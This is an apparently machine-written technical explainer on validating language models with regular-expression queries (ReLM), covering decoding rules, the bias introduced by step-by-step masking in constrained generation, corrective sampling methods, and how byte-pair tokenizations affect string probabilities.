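# Validating large language models with regular-expression queries: what grammar-based evaluation can and cannot measure

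## What a regular-expression query asks of a language model

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible string of text. A regular expression is a compact formula for a set of strings, such as all dates or all phone numbers. In a regular-expression query, the user specifies a set this way, then computes which of its strings the model can produce, which are most likely, or how much probability the whole set receives. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2023), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, introduced the method with a system called ReLM (Regular Expression engine for Language Models). They used it to look for memorized web addresses, gender bias and insults, and to test language understanding. Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated three of the four experiments on smaller samples and saw the same general trends.

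### From tokens to the probability of a string

Language models work on tokens rather than letters. A token is an integer that stands for a short run of characters, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single letter. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which ReLM ran, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One run of the model, called a forward pass, takes a sequence of tokens and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, stopping at a special end-of-sequence token or a length limit.

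The same numbers give the probability of any text a tester cares to name, whether or not the model ever writes it. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the tester multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.01 as the start of a text and " cat" a probability of 0.002 as what follows (both figures are invented). The sequence then has probability 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002. No factor exceeds one, so lengthening a string never raises its probability, and the probability of an ordinary twenty-word sentence is too small to mean much by itself. In practice, the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

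These probabilities are tiny but hardly ever zero, so without further conditions a model can produce almost any string. The tester therefore has to fix a decoding rule before asking whether the model can produce a particular string. Top-k decoding, for example, keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. With k set to 40, the model can produce a string only if every token in it ranks among the top 40 at its own step. Kuchnik and colleagues used k = 40 for their memorization and toxicity tests, k = 1,000 for language understanding, and no cutoff for bias. A claim that a model "can" output something is hard to judge without knowing which cutoff was used.

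### Patterns and automata

Regular expressions need only three operations. Concatenation puts one piece after another, the vertical bar offers a choice, and the star allows any number of repetitions, including none. Parentheses group the pieces. Most other notation is shorthand. For example, `[0-9]` is a choice among ten digits, and `{3}` repeats the preceding piece three times. ReLM's running example, `The ((cat)|(dog))`, matches only "The cat" and "The dog". A pattern such as `The answer is [a-z]*` matches infinitely many strings, because the star sets no upper limit.

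Every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, a graph of states joined by labelled transitions, with one start state and one or more accepting states. A string matches the expression exactly when its characters trace a path from the start state to an accepting state. For `The ((cat)|(dog))`, a graph with ten states is enough. It has transitions for T, h, e and the space, then splits into one branch for c, a, t and another for d, o, g, which end at the same accepting state.

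An automaton lets a tester reason about a set of strings far too large to list. For example, there are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, but the automaton for "My phone number is" followed by any such number, with the digits in groups of three, three and four, is a chain of only 32 states.

The automaton reads characters but the model reads tokens, so ReLM compiles the automaton into a second one whose transitions are tokens. This step is complicated because one string can have several tokenizations. ReLM then traverses the token automaton, querying the model as it goes. Kuchnik and colleagues define the output as the set of strings that match the pattern and that the model can emit under the chosen decoding rule.

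### A query from start to finish

The standard demonstration is a search for phone numbers that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, may have memorized. The code comes from the *ReLM* repository on the first author's GitHub account, mkuchnik.

| Part of the query | Setting in the phone-number search |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Pattern | `My phone number is ([0-9]{3}) ([0-9]{3}) ([0-9]{4})` |
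| Prefix | "My phone number is" |
| Decoding rule | top-k with k = 40 |
| Search | likeliest strings first, over all tokenizations |
| Output | the first ten matches |

The prefix is text that the tester supplies for the model to continue. Its probability is not counted, and the top-k rule does not apply to it. A query with the prefix "My phone number is" therefore tests what the model would write next, and does not measure how often the model would write those words unprompted. In ReLM, the prefix can also be a pattern.

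The search starts by running the model on the prefix. Of the 50,257 possible next tokens, it keeps those that rank in the top forty and that the automaton allows at that point. It drops an opening parenthesis, as in "(555)", even though it may well be a likely continuation, because the pattern doesn't allow one. It drops hyphenated numbers for the same reason. Each remaining token extends the text and adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the string's total. The search then repeatedly takes the unfinished string with the lowest total, runs the model on it and extends it the same way. This is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Because extending a string never lowers its total, finished strings come out in order from most to least probable. Discarding a token also discards every string that would have continued from it, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

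After about a minute, the program prints ten lines. The first is 555 555 5555, which mkuchnik describes as a widely used fake number. The same number is also the third line, because two different token sequences produce the same digits and the query allows both. The other eight also begin with 555 555 and end in groups such as 1234, 1212 or 0000.

The repository describes this as a search for the most likely, and so "potentially memorized", numbers. The word "potentially" is needed because the query only ranks numbers by probability. The top results here are filler of the kind that people type into forms, and nothing in the list points to a particular person's number. To show that a likely number was memorized, a tester needs evidence from outside the query, such as a match in the training data.

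### What the method was meant to replace

Kuchnik and colleagues objected to both multiple-choice questions and free responses, the two methods testers mostly used in 2022 and 2023 to find out what a model had learned.

A multiple-choice score depends partly on which wrong options the test writer chose. In their conference talk, Kuchnik and colleagues gave the example of George Washington's birth date, which is trivial to pick out if the alternatives are in the years 3000, 4000 and 5000. Later evidence suggests that the problem is large even in carefully built tests. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options, where guessing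 gives 10%. It could do this because the right answers look different from the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the question may not use such cues, but a high score is not proof that it didn't.

Free responses avoid this problem but are hard to grade. Adamson and Song give the example of "March 15", "March 15th" and "The Ides of March", which are all correct, though an exact comparison accepts only one of them. The model may also reply with something true but irrelevant.

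A query over a pattern was meant to be a middle ground between multiple-choice and free-response questions. The model chooses from every string that matches the pattern, so no test writer picks the alternatives, and every result has a form that a program can check. Both older formats are special cases of such a query: `The answer is ((cat)|(dog))` is a multiple-choice question, and `The answer is [a-z]*` comes close to a free response.

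Half of this argument has weakened since 2023. Chandak and colleagues also had language models grade free responses by comparing them with a reference answer. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement score of 0.97 with the true marks, where 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring. Free response with a good grader is now a practical option for plain questions of fact. There is a stronger case for a query when the probabilities themselves matter, for instance when evaluators are worried about an output too rare to show up in a few thousand samples.

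The ReLM paper describes CheckList as its nearest forerunner. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool modelled on software testing. A tester writes a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and a list of words for each slot, and the tool generates every combination. One commercial sentiment classifier failed 76.4% of the negation cases made this way. CheckList feeds finished sentences to a model and checks the answers, so unlike ReLM it needs no access to the model's internals, but it has to write out and run each sentence. ReLM adopted the idea of templates, extended it down to single characters and applied it to the text that the model generates.

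### Three uses of regular expressions that are easy to confuse

"Regex-based evaluation" usually means extracting an answer from text that the model has already written. The evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, which *ABCD* (2026) reproduces, looks for `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` and, if that fails, for a standalone capital letter from A to J. The pattern is part of the scoring and doesn't involve the model's probabilities, but it can still change the score substantially. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 mathematics problems once, then scored the same text under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases like "answer is" or a closing equation, often caught intermediate arithmetic and gave 54.59%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports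 that regex scoring substantially understates the accuracy of many models, partly because the pattern finds no answer and partly because a correct but wordy answer fails the comparison that follows. The pattern's failure rate varies; in *ABCD*, the main rules found an answer in about 98% of outputs for most models.

Developers also use regular expressions to force output into a format. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes the technique behind the Outlines library. At each step, the software removes every token that the pattern forbids, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one, and samples from them. The practice is now routine. For example, the serving engine vLLM accepts a regular expression as an option with any request, and its *Structured Outputs* page shows one that makes the model return an email address.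 *ReLLM*, a library whose name is easily confused with ReLM, does the same kind of masking.

Willard and Louf's method is close to ReLM, which they name as the most similar earlier approach, but its results support a different conclusion because forced output always fits the pattern, however improbable the pattern was. In one example, they ask a small GPT-2 model for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without a constraint, the model produces rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. When its output must match a pattern for a year in the 1900s, it returns 1952, which is wrong by 24 years. A tester who saw only the second answer would not learn that the model would otherwise have produced something different.

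The remaining use, and the one that concerns a tester here, is querying the model's probabilities. Such a query returns a ranked list, a probability or an estimate of one, which describes the model under a stated prefix and decoding rule. Regular expressions are convenient for writing these queries, but other languages can also be used. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) presents LLMCHECKER, which takes a starting text and a property written in a probabilistic logic. It follows only the most likely tokens at each step and computes, for example, the probability that biased text appears within a set number of tokens.

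### The state of the software

ReLM was a research prototype of about 7,000 lines of Python and Rust, written for GPT-2 and released under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Kuchnik and colleagues expected the design to work with other models but left that extension to future work. There is little sign that anyone maintains the code. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the repository was created in March 2023 and last changed on 2 June of that year. The index last refreshed its entry in July 2023, so it would miss any later changes, but the repository has only six commits, and its instructions still specify Python 3.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in mid-2023. Adamson and Song were still able to run the code with GPT-2 on ordinary gaming graphics cards. Anyone who wants to query a current model will probably have to port the code or rebuild the method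 on newer tools.

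## Deciding which number answers the question

Before rebuilding any software, a tester has to decide what the query should return. In the phone-number search, someone might claim that GPT-2 XL can produce a phone number after "My phone number is", that 555 555 5555 is the most likely one, that 3% of the model's continuations are phone numbers, or that 555 555 5555 makes up 40% of the phone numbers it writes (both percentages are invented). Each claim needs a different calculation. In the table below, L is the set of strings that match the pattern, and p(s) is the probability that the model, given the prefix, writes exactly the string s and then stops.

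| Result | Formula | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | whether any s in L has p(s) > 0 under the decoding rule | the model can, or cannot, produce a match with these settings |
| Likeliest match | the s in L with the largest p(s) | no other single match is more probable |
| Total mass | M = Σ p(s), summed over all s in L | a fraction M of the model's outputs will match |
| Share within the pattern | p(s) / M | of the outputs that match, this fraction will be s |

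ReLM's phone-number search lists reachable matches in order of probability, so it shows which matches are reachable and which is most likely. It doesn't compute the total probability of all matches, so it can't show each match's share of that total.

### What the model can produce

ReLM returns the strings that match a pattern and that the model can emit. Kuchnik and colleagues count a string as one the model can emit if its probability under the decoding rule is above zero. If the decoding rule has no cutoff, every string qualifies. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, which never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. ReLM then returns every string that matches the pattern, a set the tester could have written down without running the model. Kuchnik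 and colleagues call their extraction tests "vacuous" under these conditions.

Top-k decoding makes the test informative, but the answer depends on k. A token's rank does not change with k, so the smallest k at which a string becomes reachable is the worst rank among its tokens. If a string's tokens rank 3rd, 1st, 57th and 2nd at their respective steps, the model cannot produce it at k = 40 but can at k = 57. Reporting 57 is more useful than reporting "unreachable", because readers can compare it with the cutoff their own system uses.

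A reachable string may be far less likely than an unreachable one. A one-token answer that ranks 41st with a probability of 0.005 is unreachable at k = 40. A ten-token answer whose tokens all rank 40th, also with a probability of 0.005 each, is reachable, although its total probability is about 10⁻²³. Reachability is therefore mainly useful for showing that a system with the tested prefix and cutoff will never write a given string, however often it runs. It gives almost no information about how often a reachable string will appear.

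The result also depends on whether the software applies the top-k cutoff or the pattern first. ReLM applies the cutoff first. A program that first removes the tokens the pattern forbids, then applies top-k to the rest, will count every match as reachable if the pattern never allows more than k tokens at a step, as with a short multiple-choice list.

### One likely string or many unlikely ones

Suppose a tester runs the phone-number pattern on two models. Model A gives one number a probability of 0.05 and the others almost zero. Model B gives 1,000 numbers a probability of 0.0002 each. A's most likely match is 250 times as probable as B's, but B's probabilities add up to 0.2, so B writes a phone number four times as often. A is the bigger worry if its one number belongs to a real person, while an operator who wants no phone numbers in the output at all has more reason to worry about B.

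The top of a ranked list gives only a lower limit on the total probability. For model B, the ten most likely matches add up to 0.002, a hundredth of the true total. A tester who judged those ten negligible would miss that the model matches the pattern one time in five. Ranking also favours short strings, so with a pattern such as `[a-z]+`, the top result may rank first because it is short.

Total mass, by contrast, is a frequency. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain it through rejection sampling, in which a tester lets the model write freely and discards every output that doesn't match. The total mass, M, is the fraction the tester keeps, so one match takes 1/M attempts on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked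 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the SQLite database and checked the results against a grammar, a set of rules that works like a regular expression but can also describe nested structure. Only 2 of 500 outputs (0.4%) passed, or about one valid script per 250 attempts. With so few passes the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

The decoding rule also changes this number. Top-k sampling discards unlikely tokens and rescales the rest, so the probability of a rare match may fall to zero while that of a common one rises. Temperature changes the probabilities too, by sharpening or flattening them. A tester should set the temperature to 1 and remove all cutoffs to measure the model's own distribution, but use the product's settings to predict how often the product will emit a match.

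### Where a match ends

The table defines p(s) as the probability of writing s and then ending. Multiplying the token probabilities of s gives something larger, namely the probability that the output starts with s, whatever comes next. Vieira and colleagues write the relation as

p(s) = P(output starts with s) × P(end | s)

If a tester leaves out the last factor, "art" also matches the beginning of "artificial". This happened in ReLM's gender-bias test, where "art" was one of the subjects a person could be trained in. Kuchnik and colleagues found that an unusual tokenization steered the model towards text such as "The woman was trained in artificial", and "art" ranked far above every other subject.

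Omitting the end marker can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of outputs begin with the letters "art", including 7% that begin with "artificial" or "artistic", and 5% begin with "math", including 1% that begin with "mathematics". Without the end marker, "art" leads 10% to 5%, but with it, "math" leads 4% to 3%.

Leaving out the probability of stopping can also make the total meaningless. Suppose the pattern is `b+`, which matches b, bb, bbb and so on, and the model writes another b with probability 0.9 at every step and otherwise stops. The probabilities that the output starts with b, bb and bbb are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. These already add up to more than 2, because an output of bbb is counted three times. With the probability of stopping included, the terms are 0.09, 0.081, 0.0729 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 0.9, the correct probability of a match.

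Kuchnik and colleagues measured the effect on LAMBADA, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage. When the query specified only a run of letters with optional punctuation, GPT-2 XL sometimes produced a fragment, such as "J" instead of "Joran", or a word that began a longer phrase. Requiring the end-of-sequence token after the word raised accuracy from 41.6% to 65% on 500 passages.

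The end-of-sequence token suits LAMBADA because the missing word is the last one. Requiring it is too strict for a word in mid-sentence, since "trained in art and worked in Paris" would no longer count as a match for "art". In that case the pattern can end with a character that cannot continue the word, such as a space, a comma or a full stop. As long as no match is the beginning of another, the total probability of the matches is the probability that the output begins with one.

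### A large share of a small total

Dividing each match's probability by the total mass gives shares that add up to one. Vieira and colleagues point out that this is the only way to rescale the matches without changing the ratio between any two of them. *AdapTrack* (2025), which presents a method for generating constrained text, aims to preserve the same ratios. If the tester adds a third option to a pattern with two, the shares of the first two shrink, but the ratio between them stays the same.

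A share doesn't measure how often the model produces a match. Suppose a tester asks for the capital of Australia with the pattern `(Canberra|Sydney)`, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ and "Sydney" 10⁻⁹. Canberra's share is 99%, but the total is only 10⁻⁷, so the model gives one of these bare city names once in ten million outputs, perhaps because it nearly always answers in a full sentence. The 99% applies only to those rare outputs, and the model's full sentences might favour Sydney. The tester should report the total next to the share and, if the total is this small, rewrite the prefix or the pattern to cover what the model usually writes.

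### Why masking gives different shares

Step-by-step masking is the easiest way to obtain matching output. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, say that, to the best of their knowledge, all the widely used systems work this way, including Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's API. A tester might therefore collect a few hundred masked outputs and count how often each string appears to estimate its share of the model's matching output. These estimates can be wrong. For example, a model might write two-letter outputs that start with "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", it writes "x" with probability 0.01, and after "b", it writes "y" with probability 0.9. The pattern allows only "ax" and "by".

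| | ax | by |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first letter | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the second letter | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the string | 0.006 | 0.36 |
| True share (total mass 0.366) | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Share under step-by-step masking | 60% | 40% |

At the first step, both a and b can still lead to a match, so the mask removes neither and the software picks a 60% of the time. After a, the mask leaves only x, and rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. After b, it raises y from 0.9 to 1. Without the mask, the model would have followed a with something else 99% of the time, but rescaling discards this information. As a result, "ax" becomes 37 times as common as it should be, and more common than "by" when it should be less common. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the general effect as amplifying low-probability outputs.

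*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule that would produce the right shares. The software should multiply each token's probability by the expected future grammaticality, which is the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would end up with a match. In the example, this chance is 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b, so the weights for the first letter are 0.006 and 0.36, which gives shares of 1.6% and 98.4%. Masking treats this chance as 1 whenever it is above zero. For long outputs, calculating the chance exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026), a paper on training models to work under a grammar, calls generally impractical.

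Masking gives exact shares when every match is a single token, as with the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test, because there is no later step at which a match could fail. It also works when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a match. It fails worst when the pattern's constraints come at the end. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) required a sentence to end with "in the park". Guidance, a library that uses masking, produced a string that ended with "an heavily secured.in the park". Almost any text can still end with the phrase, so the mask had no effect until the end, when it forced the phrase onto whatever was there.

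### How large the distortion is in practice

Park and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with a prompt that asks for a binary string ending in 1. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, complies about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings that start with 1. Half of the permitted strings that start with 1 also end in 1, so the model could have followed both the prompt and the grammar. Under masking, only 30% of its outputs ended in 1, because the model starts with 0 about half the time and the grammar then permits only 00000.

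They also drew 2,000 outputs per problem from Mistral-7B on 36 problems in program writing and sentence parsing. On one programming problem, masking gave a correct program 12 times, while a sampler designed to approach the true shares gave one 1,588 times. On another problem, masking was correct 363 times and the corrected sampler 69 times. There, the corrected sampler was still far from the true shares, and masking happened to favour the most likely output. A score under masking can therefore be too high or too low, and a good score is not evidence that the shares are right.

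Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *The Parser Already Knows*. They used a later version of Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for small programs and measured the gap between masked and true shares as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 for these grammars and from 0.060 to 0.418 for four database queries. The distortion is thus negligible for some patterns and serious for others, so a tester can't assume it will be negligible for a new pattern.

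These figures may understate the problem. Özgü and colleagues compared the two distributions only over matching strings the model had written in 1,000 free samples. In Park and colleagues' binary test, masking overproduces 00000, a string the model would hardly ever write in reply to that prompt. A comparison restricted to the model's own samples could leave out that string and miss most of the error.

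### Recovering the true shares

Drawing more masked samples does not help. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that the divergence stayed the same no matter how many SQLite scripts they generated. The tester has to correct the samples or change how the software draws them.

The simplest correction needs only numbers that the masking software already computes. At each step, the software adds up the probabilities of the allowed tokens before rescaling them. Loula and colleagues show that each output should be weighted by the product of these sums. In the two-letter example, 100 masked outputs will contain about 60 copies of "ax" with a weight of 0.01 and 40 copies of "by" with a weight of 0.9. The weighted counts are 0.6 and 36, which gives shares of 1.6% and 98.4%. The average weight, 36.6/100 or 0.366, also estimates the total mass. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte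 Carlo* (2026) notes that shares estimated this way are consistent, meaning they approach the true shares as the sample grows, but biased, meaning they are slightly off on average for any fixed sample size.

Weighting fails when the masked samples miss the strings that carry most of the probability. In a modified version of the example, the model starts with a 99.9% of the time and then writes x with probability one in a million. The other 0.1% of outputs start with b and continue with y at 0.9 as before. The true share of "by" is now 99.9%, but masking produces "by" only once in a thousand outputs, and a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. Every weight in such a sample is equal, so the tester has no sign that the estimate of 100% for "ax" is wrong.

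Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this risk by applying the weights during generation. The software extends several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel, and regularly drops those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. Dang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Spider, a set of questions that the model must turn into database queries. Accuracy was 59.8% with plain masking and 67.2% with eight particles. The model was the same in both runs, so an evaluator who used plain masking would have underestimated its accuracy by 7.4 points.

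Dang and colleagues also found that masked output sometimes fails to match. A mask checks that some valid ending exists but not that it fits within the length limit, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit. In their function-calling test, which required commands in JSON, about 5% of outputs were invalid even with 16 particles. Checking the automaton for endings that fit in the remaining space removed these failures and made generation 10% slower than unconstrained generation, compared with 8% slower for ordinary masking. They improved the sampling further by adding a small statistical model that estimates how likely each token is to lead to a match, but this made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation.

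Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start from one masked output and revise it repeatedly. At each step, the software proposes a new masked output, or a new ending for the current one, and accepts or rejects it according to the model's probabilities. In the simplest version, it compares the weights of the two outputs. In the original two-letter example, it always accepts a move from "ax" to "by", but accepts the reverse only 0.01/0.9, or about 1%, of the time. The total mass cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to know it. Ten steps reduced the divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1, depending on the version, and the simplest version did best.

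Other corrections adjust the token probabilities. Park and colleagues' sampler, ASAp, records how much probability the mask removed during earlier outputs and makes later outputs less likely to follow the same paths. It eventually reaches the true shares, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. When Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples, it was further from the true shares than plain masking on 11 of their 14 grammars and took more than five times as long. Their own method, SHIM, trains a small predictor on 1,000 free outputs to estimate each token's chance of leading to a match. It came four to five times closer to the true shares than masking did, at nearly the same speed, though masking remained better on a few grammars.

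SHIM suits a service that uses one grammar for many requests. A tester usually runs a pattern a limited number of times and needs to know how far off the answer might be, but a learned predictor does not show this. If the pattern matches only a few hundred strings, the tester can avoid sampling by computing each string's probability and dividing it by the sum. If it matches more, the tester can save the weight of every masked output, then check whether the shares stay stable as the sample grows and whether a search for the most likely matches finds strings that the sample missed.

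## Translating the pattern into the model's tokens

All four results depend on p(s), but the model assigns probabilities to token sequences, and several sequences can spell the same string. The tester therefore has to decide which sequences count toward p(s).

### One string, many tokenizations

GPT-2's vocabulary contains "The", "Th", "he" and the three single letters, so the model can write "The" in four ways. The probabilities below are invented.

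| Token sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Th, e | 0.0001 × 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| T, he | 0.0005 × 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| T, h, e | 0.0005 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.0000025 |
| All four | sum | 0.0100425 |

A reader sees the same word however it is split into tokens, so the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, always returns the same sequence for a given text, called the canonical tokenization. In the example, this is the single token "The", which accounts for 99.6% of the string's probability.

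A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and a tokenization either cuts the string at each gap or doesn't, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. The true number is usually lower because many of the pieces are not in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations of the paper's abstract.

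### Building the token automaton

An automaton can represent all these sequences without listing them. ReLM builds it in three steps:

1. Convert the pattern into a character automaton. For "The", this is a chain of four states, numbered 0 to 3, with transitions for T, h and e.
2. From every state, try to spell every token in the vocabulary by following the transitions. From state 0, "Th" leads to state 2 and "The" leads to state 3. "This" fails at its third letter.
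3. Wherever a token fits, add a shortcut edge from the state where it starts to the state where it ends.

The automaton for "The" has six edges (T, h, e, Th, he and The), and its four paths from start to finish are the four tokenizations.

Kuchnik and colleagues give the running time as O(V·k·m), where V is the number of states, k the size of the vocabulary and m the length of the longest token. For the phone-number pattern, with 32 states and 50,257 tokens, the software makes about 1.6 million attempts without needing to run the model, and most fail at the first character.

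In *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, Cognetta and Okazaki (2024) describe the same construction using transducers, which are automata that read one sequence and write another. They combine the pattern with a transducer that reads characters and writes tokens. They also prove that if the character automaton is deterministic and as small as possible, no state in the result has two outgoing edges for the same token. Each token sequence then follows only one path, so a program that adds up the paths won't count any sequence twice.

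Tokens can cross the boundaries between parts of a pattern. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) gives the example of `(foo)+d`, where the token "food" covers the last repetition of "foo" and the "d" after it. A program that tokenized the parts separately and joined the results would miss this token. A token can also cross the end of a prefix. GPT-2's tokens usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prefix such as "My phone number is" should end without a trailing space. Otherwise, the model would have to continue from a lone space token, which seldom comes before a word or number in its training data.

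The software must replace accented letters, non-Latin characters and emoji with their bytes before it looks for shortcuts. GPT-2's tokens are sequences of bytes, and the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses up to four bytes for one character. The letter é takes two, and a token can end between them. Vieira and colleagues warn that common libraries, including transformers and tiktoken, suppress the errors that arise when they decode an incomplete character. A program that checks decoded text instead of bytes can therefore go wrong without reporting an error.

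### The canonical tokenization is not always the shortest

Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Software creates the tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens in a collection of text into a new token and recording the merge. The tokenizer splits new text into single bytes, then applies the recorded merges in order of priority until no more apply. In an example from Cognetta and Okazaki, the merges are t+o, g+y, l+o, p+o and lo+gy, in that order, and "topology" becomes to, po, logy.

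Kuchnik and colleagues write that in practice the canonical tokenization is the shortest one. This is often true, since merging shortens the sequence, but byte-pair encoding doesn't guarantee it. Vieira and colleagues give a counterexample from GPT-2. The canonical form of "Thinging" has three tokens (T, hing, ing), although the vocabulary also allows two (Th, inging), because the tokenizer merges the h with the letters after it before it can merge the T and the h.

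Geh and colleagues report a similar case in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. The canonical form of " tongueless" is " tong", "uel", "ess", which has 47.4% of the word's probability, while the shorter " tongue", "less" has 51.8%. A program that keeps the sequence with the fewest tokens would therefore sometimes discard the canonical form and keep one that never occurs in training data, so it is safer to get the canonical form by running the tokenizer.

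### Keeping only canonical sequences

Kuchnik and colleagues list three ways to restrict a query to canonical tokenizations. The simplest is to write out every matching string and tokenize each one. This works for ten school subjects but not for ten billion phone numbers.

Another approach is to search the full token automaton and back up whenever a sequence turns out not to be canonical. Vieira and colleagues proved that a byte-pair sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so the search only needs to check the newest pair at each step. For example, the tokenizer turns "th" followed by "e" into "the", so the search can drop any sequence as soon as "e" follows "th". A table of all possible pairs would have about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2, so the researchers test each pair as it comes up.

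The remaining option is to build the restriction into the automaton. For every merge, in the tokenizer's order, the software replaces the old path instead of adding a shortcut beside it. Cognetta and Okazaki proved that this takes polynomial time in the size of the pattern and the vocabulary. The result is surprising because an automaton must work from left to right, and byte-pair encoding doesn't. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe, 2024) gives another algorithm for building an automaton that operates on correct tokenizations.

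Real tokenizers complicate the pair test. GPT-2's tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks and never merges across a cut. If "Hi," is followed by two line breaks and the letter I, the line breaks stay separate tokens. If the text ends after the line breaks, they become one token. Whether the pair of line-break tokens is canonical therefore depends on what follows it. Vieira and colleagues handled such cases with a list of exceptions, which occasionally lets a non-canonical sequence through.

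A tester can catch the remaining errors by decoding each finished sequence, tokenizing the text again and comparing the new tokens with the original ones. With a tokenizer like GPT-2's, this check is only reliable on finished sequences. A partial sequence that ends in two separate line-break tokens would fail, even though a following letter would make the sequence canonical.

### How often models leave the canonical form

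A model trained only on canonical sequences can still generate non-canonical ones. Kuchnik and colleagues found that about 3% of random, unprompted samples from GPT-2 and 2% of those from GPT-2 XL were non-canonical.

These percentages depend on sample length, because a single irregular pair makes the whole sample non-canonical. If, hypothetically, one pair in 10,000 were irregular, about 3% of 300-token outputs and nearly 10% of 1,000-token outputs would be non-canonical. Geh and colleagues found that longer outputs were less likely to be canonical. Most of the non-canonical outputs they examined were not English, and many contained code or Unicode characters.

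Results from Vieira and colleagues imply much higher rates of non-canonical sequences for long outputs. They calculated how much better a model would predict real text if it could write only canonical sequences. For the smallest GPT-2, with outputs of up to 1,024 tokens, the improvement was 1.9 bits per string. By their formula, about 2⁻¹·⁹, or 27%, of the model's outputs are therefore canonical from beginning to end. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure is about 38%. Both figures are approximate, partly because of the line-break problem, but they show that a tester can't apply the 2 to 3% figure to long outputs.

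### How much probability the other tokenizations hold

A tester usually has particular strings in mind and needs to know how much of their probability the canonical tokenization misses. Cao and Rimell (2021) argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* that evaluators should sum a string's probability over all its tokenizations. Summing lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by up to 1.9%. The largest reduction was on scientific abstracts, which differed most from the news text the model was trained on.

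In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues extended the test to GPT-2 and to BLOOM, a multilingual model. They used sequences of 800 tokens to estimate the gap between the log-likelihoods of the canonical form and the full sum. The gap was below 0.5% in most cases. The last column below converts their results into a probability ratio for a 100-character string with the average gap.

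| Text | Model | Gap in log-likelihood | Gap in bits per character | Sum ÷ canonical, 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% | 0.0050 | 1.4 |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% | 0.0307 | 8.4 |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% | 0.0204 | 4.1 |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.23% | 0.0020 | 1.1 |
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% | 0.0008 | 1.1 |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% | 0.0163 | 3.1 |
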